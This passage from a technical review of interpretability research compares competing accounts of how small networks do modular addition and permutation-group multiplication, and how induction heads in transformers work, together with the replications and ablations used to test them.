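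Experiments support this. The side-by-side MLPs in the re-analysis formed tori, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four directions. They also had high distance irrelevance and low gradient symmetricity. Zhong's team had found very high distance irrelevance in the same design in 2023 but did not explain it.

| | Clock | Pizza | Torus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the MLP receives at one frequency | The summed angle | The two points added together | The two points kept separate |
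| Shape | Circle | Disc | Torus |
| Dimensions | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Distance irrelevance | High | Low | High |
| Gradient symmetricity | Low | High | Low |

The networks that Sager and colleagues trained take their inputs side by side, the design that produces a torus. They cannot be clocks in the strict sense, because nothing before the first hidden layer can multiply. The team concludes only that the networks are not pizzas, which is more cautious than the scores might suggest. A second test supports this conclusion. Adding the pizza's formula to the clock's explained at most 0.12 percentage points more of the variance in the logits, compared with 19 points for an artificial pizza.

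The high scores are therefore not evidence against the claim that clocks do not occur naturally. A counterexample would have to be a network with working attention whose MLP inputs lie on a circle, with the middle of the disc empty. Measuring distance irrelevance or gradient symmetricity cannot reveal such a network.

### How many neurons make one answer

If the MLP receives a disc, it still has to turn it into a clean answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using MLPs that add the two inputs before the hidden layer. With 512 neurons and modulus 23, each neuron settled on one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase. This is Gromov's condition for the case where both inputs share a phase.

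A single neuron gives a poor answer because its output mixes the right signal with errors that depend on its phase. He and his colleagues compare the network to a majority vote, in which many neurons with different phases cancel one another's errors. For squaring neurons with evenly balanced phases and every frequency equally represented, they proved that the remaining errors are two false peaks in the logits, one at twice each input, each half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 3 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer is 12 and the false peaks are at 6 and 18. These false peaks are another form of the pizza algorithm's weakness, because they come from a squared version of the same factor in a − b. The network still answers correctly if its weights are large enough to produce a sufficient gap between the right peak and the false ones.

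He and colleagues also took a trained ReLU network and swapped ReLU for another function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4 percent with a straight line or a cube, no better than guessing among 23 answers. ReLU is half a straight line plus half an absolute value, and evidently only the absolute value matters. The pizza account would predict this result, which comes from different networks and a different team.

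Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, describe the MLP as computing a numerical integral, an estimate of the area under a curve made by adding up strips. The pizza's formulas show how this can work. Suppose the arrow lies at angle t and the neurons' phases φ are spread evenly round the circle. Each neuron computes ReLU(cos(t − φ)), and its output weight is proportional to cos 2φ. With four neurons, a quarter turn apart, the total is exactly |cos t| − |sin t|, the approximation that Zhong's team used. Each extra neuron adds a strip, and the total approaches a multiple of cos 2t. The integral and the absolute values are the same calculation with different numbers of neurons, and the majority vote is another description of the same cancelling of errors.

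### The approximate Chinese remainder account

McCracken and colleagues describe the whole network more abstractly. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number can be recovered from its remainders if the divisors share no factors. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves 4 when divided by 7 and 1 when divided by 13, it must be 53. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a *coset*, and only one number belongs to both sets.

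In a network that adds modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 has a wave that repeats exactly every 6 numbers. It therefore responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on, a set called a coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, the same wave falls just short of repeating after 6 numbers. The responses to 0, 6 and 12 are then similar but gradually diverge, and McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. On their account, each frequency narrows the answer to approximate cosets, and a few frequencies together narrow it to one number.

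They also work out how many frequencies this takes. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm. For n = 113, an even chance of a margin above a tenth of m takes 4 frequencies. Squaring the modulus, to 12,769, raises this only to 8. This is the logarithmic growth, mentioned earlier, that the team found in trained networks.

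That result supports only part of the account. The calculation starts from the sum of cosines that Nanda's team had already fitted to its logits, and it would hold equally for a network of clocks. The result was new, but it follows from what the accounts share, so it cannot help to choose between them. More specific evidence comes from modulus 66, where every design favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. With a prime modulus there are no exact cosets to favour, and the Chinese remainder theorem is closer to an analogy.

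### Which accounts conflict

Under Méloux and colleagues' rule, described earlier, two explanations conflict only if they simplify the network in the same way and still differ. Most of the apparent disagreements here are therefore not conflicts. Approximate cosets describe what a neuron responds to, while the majority vote and the integral describe how the neurons' outputs add up, so all three can be true of one network.

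The two teams' accounts of individual neurons are also mostly compatible. Nanda's team modelled the neurons' outputs after ReLU as products of waves, while McCracken's team modelled the inputs to ReLU as simple sums of waves. Both descriptions can fit the same neuron because applying ReLU to a sum of waves creates products.

The clock and pizza accounts conflict when both are applied to Model B. They predict different shapes at the same point in the network, and the released checkpoint fits the pizza better. Both can accurately be called approximate Chinese remainder algorithms, but that description doesn't resolve the conflict because it leaves out the difference between them. The view that each account is partial fits most of this history. However, the clock account appears to be wrong, not just incomplete, about what the MLP receives, and analysts found this only by re-examining the same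 weights.

Analysts who agree on the algorithm should not expect to agree on its components. Sager and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights and the same data, changing only how strongly each neuron learned. One version spread the computation over the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first hidden layer, and the other over about 254. Both passed the team's checks for the same algorithm. The shared formula for the logits explained only 57 percent of their variance in the first version and 42 percent in the second, compared with 95 percent in the original transformer. But when fitted on the training inputs alone, the formula still gave the right answer for every input pair the networks had not seen.

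## Two accounts of group multiplication and the third that joined them

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks called group multiplication. A *group* is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set. (The rule must be associative, one element must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it.) The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The group S5 consists of the 120 *permutations*, or rearrangements, of five objects. Combining two permutations means doing one after the other, and the order matters. Here xy means doing y first, then x.

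Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine permutations, and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* copied their setup. The network, an MLP with 128 ReLU neurons, receives two permutations, x and y, and gives a logit to each of the 120 possible answers. Each neuron adds a number that depends only on x to a number that depends only on y, applies ReLU to the sum, and raises or lowers the logits through its output weights. The two teams disagreed about what these numbers represent.

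### Cosets and representations

A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group. The 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place form one, because doing two of them in a row still leaves it in place. A *coset* is the set produced by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation. For example, doing each of these 24 permutations and then a fixed one that sends 1 to 5 gives exactly the 24 permutations that send 1 to 5. Sorting all 120 permutations by where they send 1 therefore gives five cosets of 24.

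A *representation* assigns each group element a square matrix, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their product. The obvious choice for S5 is the set of 5×5 matrices that rearrange a list of five numbers. These matrices all leave a list of five equal numbers unchanged. Splitting off that direction leaves the four-dimensional *standard* representation, which is *irreducible* because it can't be split further.

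S5 has seven irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of the one-dimensional representations, the *sign*, is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. Multiplying the matrices of the standard representation by the sign gives the other four-dimensional representation, *sign-standard*.

### The first account: multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps. Here ρ(x) is the matrix for x in some representation.

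1. The embeddings turn x and y into ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. The ReLU neurons multiply these to get ρ(xy).
3. For each possible answer z, the output weights compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy) times ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the inverse of z.

The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when z = xy. In the standard representation, the trace equals the number of objects the permutation leaves in place minus 1, so it is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any wrong one. For modular addition, the irreducible representations are rotations at different frequencies, so the trigonometric algorithm of the previous section is a special case.

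The team tested this closely on one S5 network. Its embeddings used only 17 of the 120 available dimensions, those belonging to the sign and standard representations. The traces for those two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing ρ(xy) for the standard representation from the neurons' outputs raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing evenly among the 120 answers. The team found the same pattern in networks of two designs trained on seven groups.

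The second step remained a conjecture for larger matrices. The team showed exactly how four ReLU neurons multiply two signs, each +1 or −1, and expected larger matrices to work similarly. In the neurons that used the standard representation, the product ρ(xy) also accounted for only 11.3 percent of the variance, compared with 39.6 percent for ρ(x) and 37.1 percent for ρ(y). The team suspected that the remaining 12.1 percent was a by-product of multiplying with ReLU.

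### The second account: testing for cosets

Stander's team found that the raw numbers x and y contribute to each neuron took only a few distinct values. In the first such neuron they noticed, permutations in the same coset of a 20-element subgroup had nearly the same value.

Their worked example is a neuron that tests whether xy sends 1 to 5. This happens when y sends 1 to some position and x sends that position to 5. The neuron's value for x is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which position x sends to 5. Its value for y is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where y sends 1. If x sends 2 to 5 and y sends 1 to 2, the values are 2 and −2, which cancel. If y sends 1 to 4 instead, the total is 4 and the neuron fires. Its output weights then favour the other 96 answers over the 24 that send 1 to 5.

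A negative total also rules those 24 answers out, but ReLU turns it into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to handle those cases. Together, the 25 tests of the form "does xy send a to b?" identify any permutation.

The team trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects. More than 99.2 percent of the neurons were at least loosely concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup, and most were almost perfectly concentrated. Removing the neurons that failed this loose test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it by at most 2 percentage points in the other two.

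Stander's team also argued that much of Chughtai's evidence fits cosets equally well. In the standard representation, the trace for answer z is the number of objects that z and xy send to the same place, minus 1. A network that only counted the cosets that z and xy share would produce the same number, so we cannot tell from the logits whether a network multiplies matrices or counts cosets. The team found no representation matrices in the weights and no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation.

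The coset account also had gaps. A function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several irreducible representations, yet each neuron used only one, and the team could not explain why. Wu and colleagues later pointed out that it also does not specify which values the network needs. Many other sets of values would cancel in the same places as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and some would make the neuron fire too weakly to be useful.

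### The third account: vectors that trade places

Wu and colleagues found a structure that supplies the missing values. A *ρ-set* is a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange among themselves. In the standard representation of S5, the smallest useful ρ-set has five vectors, one for each object, evenly spaced in four dimensions. A permutation that sends 1 to 5 moves the first vector onto the fifth. For permutations of four objects, the vectors are three-dimensional and point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Wu and colleagues extracted such a tetrahedron directly from the weights of a trained network.

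Each neuron uses a pair of vectors from the ρ-set, b and b′, and a further vector a, which all the neurons in the circuit share. Up to scale, its weights are:

- for x: b · ρ(x)a
- for y: −a · ρ(y)b′
- for each answer z: −b · ρ(z)b′

A complete circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so five vectors give 25 neurons. Each neuron corresponds to one question of the form "does xy send a to b?" The shared vector a gives each of the five positions a value, and the neurons compare these values. In Stander's neuron, for example, the values are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

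One can now follow the calculation to the end. For each object, the circuit compares the position where y actually sends it with the position where y would have had to send it for z to be the answer. If the second position has the higher value, z loses the difference. The right answer loses nothing, because the two positions are always the same. For a wrong answer, some of the differences are not zero, but they add up to zero over the five objects, so at least one is positive and z loses points. (This assumes that the five positions have different values.)

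The account also shows how the two earlier ones are related. Chughtai's team had found that each neuron's weights are combinations of the matrix entries of a single irreducible representation, a property that Wu and colleagues call *irrep sparsity*. Stander's team had found *coset concentration*, meaning that the weights are constant on the cosets of some subgroup. Neither property implies the other. The trace of the standard representation is irrep-sparse but not constant on cosets, since it equals 4 only at the identity. A function that is 1 for permutations sending 1 to 5 and 0 for the rest is constant on cosets but not irrep-sparse, since it mixes the standard representation with a constant.

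A weight function with both properties must have the form a · ρ(g)b, where b belongs to a ρ-set. Wu and colleagues call this a *projected ρ-set*. The proof first lists the function's value on each coset. Permutations shuffle the cosets, so they act on such lists through matrices. This action splits into irreducible representations, and the function splits into one term for each. Irrep sparsity means that only one term is nonzero, and that term has the form a · ρ(g)b, where b is the projection of one coset's basis vector onto ρ's part of the space. Permutations shuffle the basis vectors and therefore their projections, so the projections form a ρ-set.

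For a single set of weights in a single neuron, then, the third account is exactly the first two combined. It also describes how a neuron's input weights relate to its output weights, and how one neuron relates to the next.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since explained part of this pattern in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They studied an idealised version of training, in which the neurons square their inputs and the network sees every pair. They proved that each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation, with its input and output weights related much as Wu's team had observed. This answers the question Stander's team left open, for a simplified network. The theorem does not require the vectors to form a ρ-set, so it does not explain the cosets.

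### Why networks prefer one representation to another

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 from different random starting points. The networks learned the standard representation much more often than sign-standard, even though sign-standard gives better performance for weights of a given size. The researchers had expected the choice between these two four-dimensional representations to be arbitrary, since they seemed equally complex.

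Wu and colleagues' account explains the preference. In sign-standard, odd permutations also reverse the vectors, so a ρ-set needs the five vectors and their opposites, 10 in all. A complete circuit then needs 10 × 10 = 100 of the network's 128 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation. The six-dimensional representation would need 400 neurons, and none of the 50 networks learned it.

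The middle of the ranking fits less well. One five-dimensional representation needs only 36 neurons, but Chughtai and colleagues describe it as about as common as sign-standard. Still, the neuron count yields a prediction about data that Wu's team had not collected, and neither earlier account made that prediction.

Wu's neuron count may also settle a question that a later theory leaves open. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) use the group alone to predict, before training, which part of the embedding space a network will end up using. Confining the embeddings of S5 networks to such a part from the start cut the median time to generalise from 64,050 training steps to 150. For S5, their theory gives two smallest candidates, each with 16 dimensions, but doesn't determine which one a network will use. If these correspond to the two four-dimensional representations,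 as their size suggests, Wu's count favours the standard one.

### Turning an account into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested their account mainly with the scoring method described earlier, in which a program uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying all 14,400 input pairs. They call this guarantee a *compact proof*, and it must hold even if the explanation is wrong.

The program has four steps:

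1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find its margin, the gap between the right answer's logit and the best wrong one.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must get all of these right.

With the ρ-set account, the second step takes little computation. In the idealised network, the logit for z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so every pair of inputs has the same margin and the program has to check only one pair.

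The team trained 100 networks on S5 and tried each method on them.

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | |
| Cosets | 0% | |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent because it was close to 100 percent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. The team examined the failures and found 45 networks that departed from the account. In some, the vector a varied from neuron to neuron. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had got stuck at a poor solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the MLP in modular addition approximates an integral.

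The 91.7 percent figure excludes these 45 networks, so it measures how well the account works only where it applies. Results were worse for other groups, with the account failing for 48 percent of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78 percent of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five. The 0.75 seconds also excludes the search for each network's ρ-sets. The team describes one step of that search as fragile, and ran it several times per network to find the explanation with the best guarantee. Choosing the best is legitimate because a wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee.

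The zero for cosets is harder to interpret because the program has to assume the worst case wherever the coset account does not specify a weight. The resulting margins were too small to guarantee anything. Wu and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions may have been unnecessary, so the zero does not show that the account is false. The networks' actual accuracy was almost perfect, and all 100 had both irrep sparsity and coset concentration, including the 45 that the ρ-set account does not explain.

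### Why the interventions did not decide

Stander's team had already tested its account by altering the networks. It swapped the weights for x and y, reversed their signs, replaced ReLU with the absolute value and added noise. The results matched its predictions. Using the absolute value reduced the loss, and the team argued that the matrix account would not have predicted this.

Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only 0, so the coset account cannot hold. The table gives the mean accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

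| Intervention | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had an effect in the same direction in both sets of networks. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss in the addition networks too. As in the previous section, only the absolute-value half of ReLU contributes to the answer, so the replacement roughly doubles the useful signal. Any algorithm with this property would pass the test, whether or not it uses cosets.

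If McCracken and colleagues are right that networks adding modulo a prime use approximate cosets, the addition networks in this comparison were running a close relative of the coset algorithm. The interventions would then have failed to distinguish two similar algorithms, which is less serious than failing to distinguish unrelated ones. Either way, the interventions could have produced evidence against the coset account, but the results they did produce gave it little support.

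### Did the first two accounts contradict each other?

Lan and colleagues fairly describe the first two teams' conclusions as contradictory. One team said that the network multiplies matrices, while the other looked for this multiplication and found it only for the sign.

Their measurements, however, agree closely. Dividing up variance as Chughtai's team did, about 39 percent of the variance of the coset neuron in the worked example comes from x alone, 39 percent from y alone and 12 percent from xy, with 11 percent left over. Chughtai's team had measured 40, 37, 11 and 12 percent in its own neurons. The worked example uses evenly spaced values, and uneven ones would change the split somewhat. The team's neurons were behaving much as coset neurons should, and the leftover it attributed to imperfect multiplication is about the size that a coset neuron would produce.

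The same goes for Chughtai and colleagues' most direct evidence, which is that they could recover the matrices ρ(xy) almost exactly from the neurons' outputs. Before recovering them, they discarded everything in those outputs that was not a combination of the entries of ρ(xy). A full set of 25 coset neurons would also pass that test.

The matrix account was also fairly close as a description of the whole circuit. Wu and colleagues' formula for the logits is equivalent to the trace of ρ(z⁻¹)ρ(x)Mρ(y), where M is a fixed matrix that depends on the ρ-set and a. If M were the identity, this would be the formula Chughtai's team proposed.

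Lan and colleagues' claim that inconsistent methods made the two accounts incomparable is harder to defend, because Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using two definitions and a short proof. The first two teams differed mainly in how they looked at the weights. Chughtai's team projected them onto representations, while Stander's plotted their raw values.

Each team had seen the other's pattern. In an appendix, Chughtai and colleagues show a plot in which the embeddings cluster into cosets of a 12-element subgroup, and say they cannot tell whether this is meaningful. Stander's team noticed early on that activity concentrated on single representations, but came to regard this as a side effect of the cosets. So it is not obvious that a shared checklist would have helped either team.

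All three teams trained their own networks. Wu and colleagues used a slightly different training procedure that needed a tenth as many passes through the data, and they noticed no important difference in the finished networks. But the ρ-set account fits only about half of the networks they trained, so we can't tell whether it fits the one Chughtai and colleagues analyzed in 2023 without re-analyzing that checkpoint.

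## Induction heads, where the mechanism was replicated and its importance disputed

Induction heads occur in language models trained on ordinary text, whereas the networks in the modular addition and group multiplication comparisons learned only those artificial tasks. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, in small transformers with attention heads but no MLPs. Later teams have largely confirmed how these heads work, but researchers still disagree about how much of a language model's ability depends on them.

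### How two heads complete a name

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that begins "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into two tokens, "N" and "athan". After a lone "N" it might predict "athan" or "ancy", but here it assigns much more probability to "athan", which followed "N" earlier in the text.

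An attention head computes a *query* at the current position and a *key* at each earlier one. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query, and brings back a third quantity, the *value*, from there. Two heads in different layers can then produce the prediction:

1. A *previous-token head* in an early layer acts at the position of "athan". It attends one position back and adds the information "preceded by N" to the residual stream.
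2. An *induction head* in a later layer acts at the final "N". Its query matches keys that contain "preceded by N", so it attends to "athan".
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it attends to, which raises the logit for "athan".

The procedure works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It needs two layers because nothing at the position of "athan" indicates which token came before until the previous-token head has acted.

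*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2. In this mechanism, an earlier head at the final "N" finds the first "N" and copies its position. The induction head moves that position forward by one and attends there. Both mechanisms make the induction head attend to "athan", so an analyst who checks only where the head attends cannot tell which mechanism the model uses.

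### Three claims in one paper

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights. They claimed that induction heads exist in language models of all sizes with more than one layer, that these heads work by the mechanism just described, and that they may be responsible for most in-context learning. The three claims need different kinds of evidence.

For the first claim, the team defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (*prefix matching*) and raise that token's logit (*copying*). Random tokens rule out ordinary associations between words. Heads that fit this definition formed in every series of models except those with one layer.

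The second claim rests on evidence from small attention-only models, where the team could find both halves of the mechanism in the weights. The team could not do this for models with MLPs.

*In-context learning*, the subject of the third claim, is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Early in training, this drop grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss). A drop of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on average, at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models showed this jump only after the team altered them so that each key could include the previous token.

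Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models with MLPs and only correlational for the largest models, where they did not run this test. They also suggested that the abrupt change might instead be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

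### The replications printed with the paper

Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers who were already studying induction heads to comment, and printed two replications.

Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, had reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers. To test the mechanism, Redwood replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost under ablation this recovered. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99 percent, so that head did almost exactly what the account says. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65 percent. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered a further 10 percent, which left about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

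Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of public models. Lieberum found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. In a text that repeated the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, one head in the largest GPT-2 attended from nearly every repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time.

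Lieberum found evidence of induction heads in models that Anthropic had not trained. Redwood's result supports both their existence and the proposed mechanism. Neither replication tested whether induction heads cause most in-context learning.

### A stricter test of the mechanism

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, retested the mechanism more strictly using path patching. This method is a simpler form of *causal scrubbing*, which Redwood researchers introduced in 2022.

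In causal scrubbing, the analyst states a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter and what information each part uses. The test swaps in activations from other texts wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. For example, if the previous-token head passes on only the preceding token, its output at "athan" should be interchangeable with its output at any token that follows "N" in another text. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis receive activations from unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

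Path patching tests only which routes through the network matter, while causal scrubbing also tests claims about what information each part uses.

The Redwood team trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer and identified one previous-token head and two induction heads. To test a hypothesis about the induction heads, the team fed unrelated text into every route through them that the hypothesis left out. A score of 0 percent means the hypothesis did no better than treating both induction heads as irrelevant, and 100 percent means the loss on every token stayed the same.

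| Hypothesis | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| The three-step mechanism alone | 28.2% |
| Also counting token information that arrives through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also counting matches of up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also counting "parroting" by one of the heads | 73.5% |

The parroting head attends to some earlier tokens because tokens of that kind tend to recur, whatever the current token is. The team noticed this by looking at where the third hypothesis failed. The hypothesis left about a quarter of the effect unexplained on passages where induction helps, but more than half on passages where copying any earlier token helps.

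The simplest hypothesis scored 28.2 percent in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path-patching test, while the simple rule in Scherlis's replication recovered about 65 percent. The figures don't conflict, because the tests differ. Scherlis idealised only where the induction head attends, while path patching also restricted the information the head could copy. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also counted every change in loss as an error, so a better prediction on one token could not offset a worse one on another.

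Both studies found that the basic mechanism is real and that longer matches add to it. They come from the same organisation, so they are less independent than studies by unconnected teams. Still, each test could have produced evidence against the original description. The history fits the partial-accounts view well, because that description was right about the main route but left out other things the same heads do.

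### When removing a head changes nothing

The evidence for the third claim depends heavily on ablation, and ablation can mislead when several heads do the same job. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in a two-layer attention-only transformer. The network received two labelled images, then a third to label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to get the right label from the context.

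All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. Ablating any one of them hardly affected accuracy, and removing even the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. When the team kept only the strongest head and ablated the other seven, accuracy was still about 98 percent, and the other seven could also reach about 98 percent without it. An analyst who only ablated heads one at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered much.

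The first layer was also redundant, with three previous-token heads feeding the induction heads in overlapping combinations. When the team trained the network with only one working head in the second layer, it still learned the task, though more slowly.

Singh and colleagues' network was tiny, but Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found similar redundancy in full language models. Each test text was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The gain from repetition is how much the loss falls from the first 128 tokens to the copy. Wang ablated the five heads in each model that scored highest for induction, then a larger group of heads closely connected by their weights.

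| Model | Heads in the model | Gain removed with the five heads | Gain removed with the larger group (number of heads) | Gain removed with as many random heads from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% (30) | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% (47) | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% (184) | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% (25) | 6.9% |
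| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% (443) | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% (32) | 63.5% |

A figure above 100 percent means that the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first one. The 63.7 percent for GPT-Neo is weak evidence about induction heads, because removing random heads from that model can do as much damage. Wang excludes that model, which leaves a range of 3.6 to 60.8 percent.

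The range is better explained by differences in how well each model's remaining heads can take over than by the share of heads removed. Five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, but share can't fully explain the range because Pythia-2.8B has more heads than either of the larger GPT-2 models and still loses far more of the gain when five are removed. In GPT-2 small, removing the five destroyed 60.8 percent of the gain, and removing only the other 25 heads in the group destroyed 72.9 percent. Together these losses far exceed the 94.7 percent lost when the whole group was removed, so the two sets overlap in what they do.

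Wang's map also gives some support to the mechanism itself. Wang found from GPT-2 small's weights alone that one previous-token head wrote most strongly into the keys of all five induction heads, as the original account requires. But ablating that head removed only 1.9 percent of the gain. Other previous-token heads may do the same job, as in Singh's network, or the second mechanism that Olsson's team suspected in GPT-2 may take over.

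This test measures only literal copying, the behaviour that defines an induction head. Even for literal copying, the importance of the best-known heads depends on which model an analyst chooses.

### Learning a task from examples

Many researchers use "in-context learning" in a narrower sense than a falling loss, to mean *few-shot learning*. They give a model a few examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and ask it to complete another. A literal induction head would seem to be of limited use here, because the right answer may not appear anywhere in the prompt.

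Two teams independently proposed another mechanism for in-context learning. Certain heads produce a *function vector*, a pattern of activity that represents the task. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples. To find the heads responsible, an analyst averages each head's output over many prompts for one task. The analyst then inserts that average into a prompt whose example answers are shuffled, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

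Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They took the top 2 percent of heads on each score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. But the scores were related, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads.

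When Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads in order of their induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. But when they kept the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion weights did about as little harm as ablating random ones. Ablating function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Some of the importance that earlier studies assigned to induction heads was probably due to heads that scored highly on both measures.

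The results differed for the measure Olsson's team used, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. A head can therefore matter for one kind of in-context learning while hardly affecting the other.

Yin and Steinhardt also point to scale, since earlier work relied on small models. That is fair for the ablations, which Olsson and colleagues ran only on models with up to six layers. But their correlational evidence came from models with up to 13 billion weights, nearly twice the size of the largest in the 2025 comparison.

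### Induction without copying

Olsson and colleagues expected induction heads to do more than copy, and suggested that the same heads might also continue a passage the way a similar earlier passage had continued. In their largest model, they found heads that passed the test on random tokens and also did more abstract work. One attended to the matching words in earlier sentences while the model translated between English, French and German. Another distinguished lines such as "March snake" from lines such as "blue pear", and directed about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. The team selected these examples and presented them as evidence that the idea was plausible.

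Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined all the heads of Llama3-70B on an abstract task. Each prompt contained groups of three random tokens that followed a rule, either ABA (the third repeats the first) or ABB (the third repeats the second). After two complete groups, the model correctly finished a third group of new tokens 95 percent of the time. A literal induction head could not do this, because the groups share only the rule.

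The team describes three stages:

1. Heads in early layers represent each token by its role, A or B.
2. Heads in middle layers predict which role comes next. Yang and colleagues call them symbolic induction heads.
3. Heads in later layers find the token that has this role in the unfinished group.

To find the heads in the second stage, the team patched one head's output at a time from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt with the same tokens and checked whether the answer changed from A to B. When the team ablated the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to almost zero.

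Across all the model's heads, this effect had a correlation of only 0.13 with the standard induction-head score, but 0.82 with the function-vector score. On this task, then, the heads that do abstract induction are mostly not literal induction heads and are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. This is evidence against the suggestion that one set of heads does both literal and abstract induction, though a few heads may still do both.

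Whether the findings agree also depends on how much agreement is required. Olsson and colleagues suggested that certain heads carry out an algorithm that finds a similar earlier case and continues the same way. Yang and colleagues found a version of that algorithm in different heads.

### What depends on definitions

The studies use "induction head" and "in-context learning" in several ways.

| Study | What counts as an induction head | What counts as in-context learning |
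|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Attends to the token after an earlier match and raises its logit | Lower loss at the 500th token than at the 50th |
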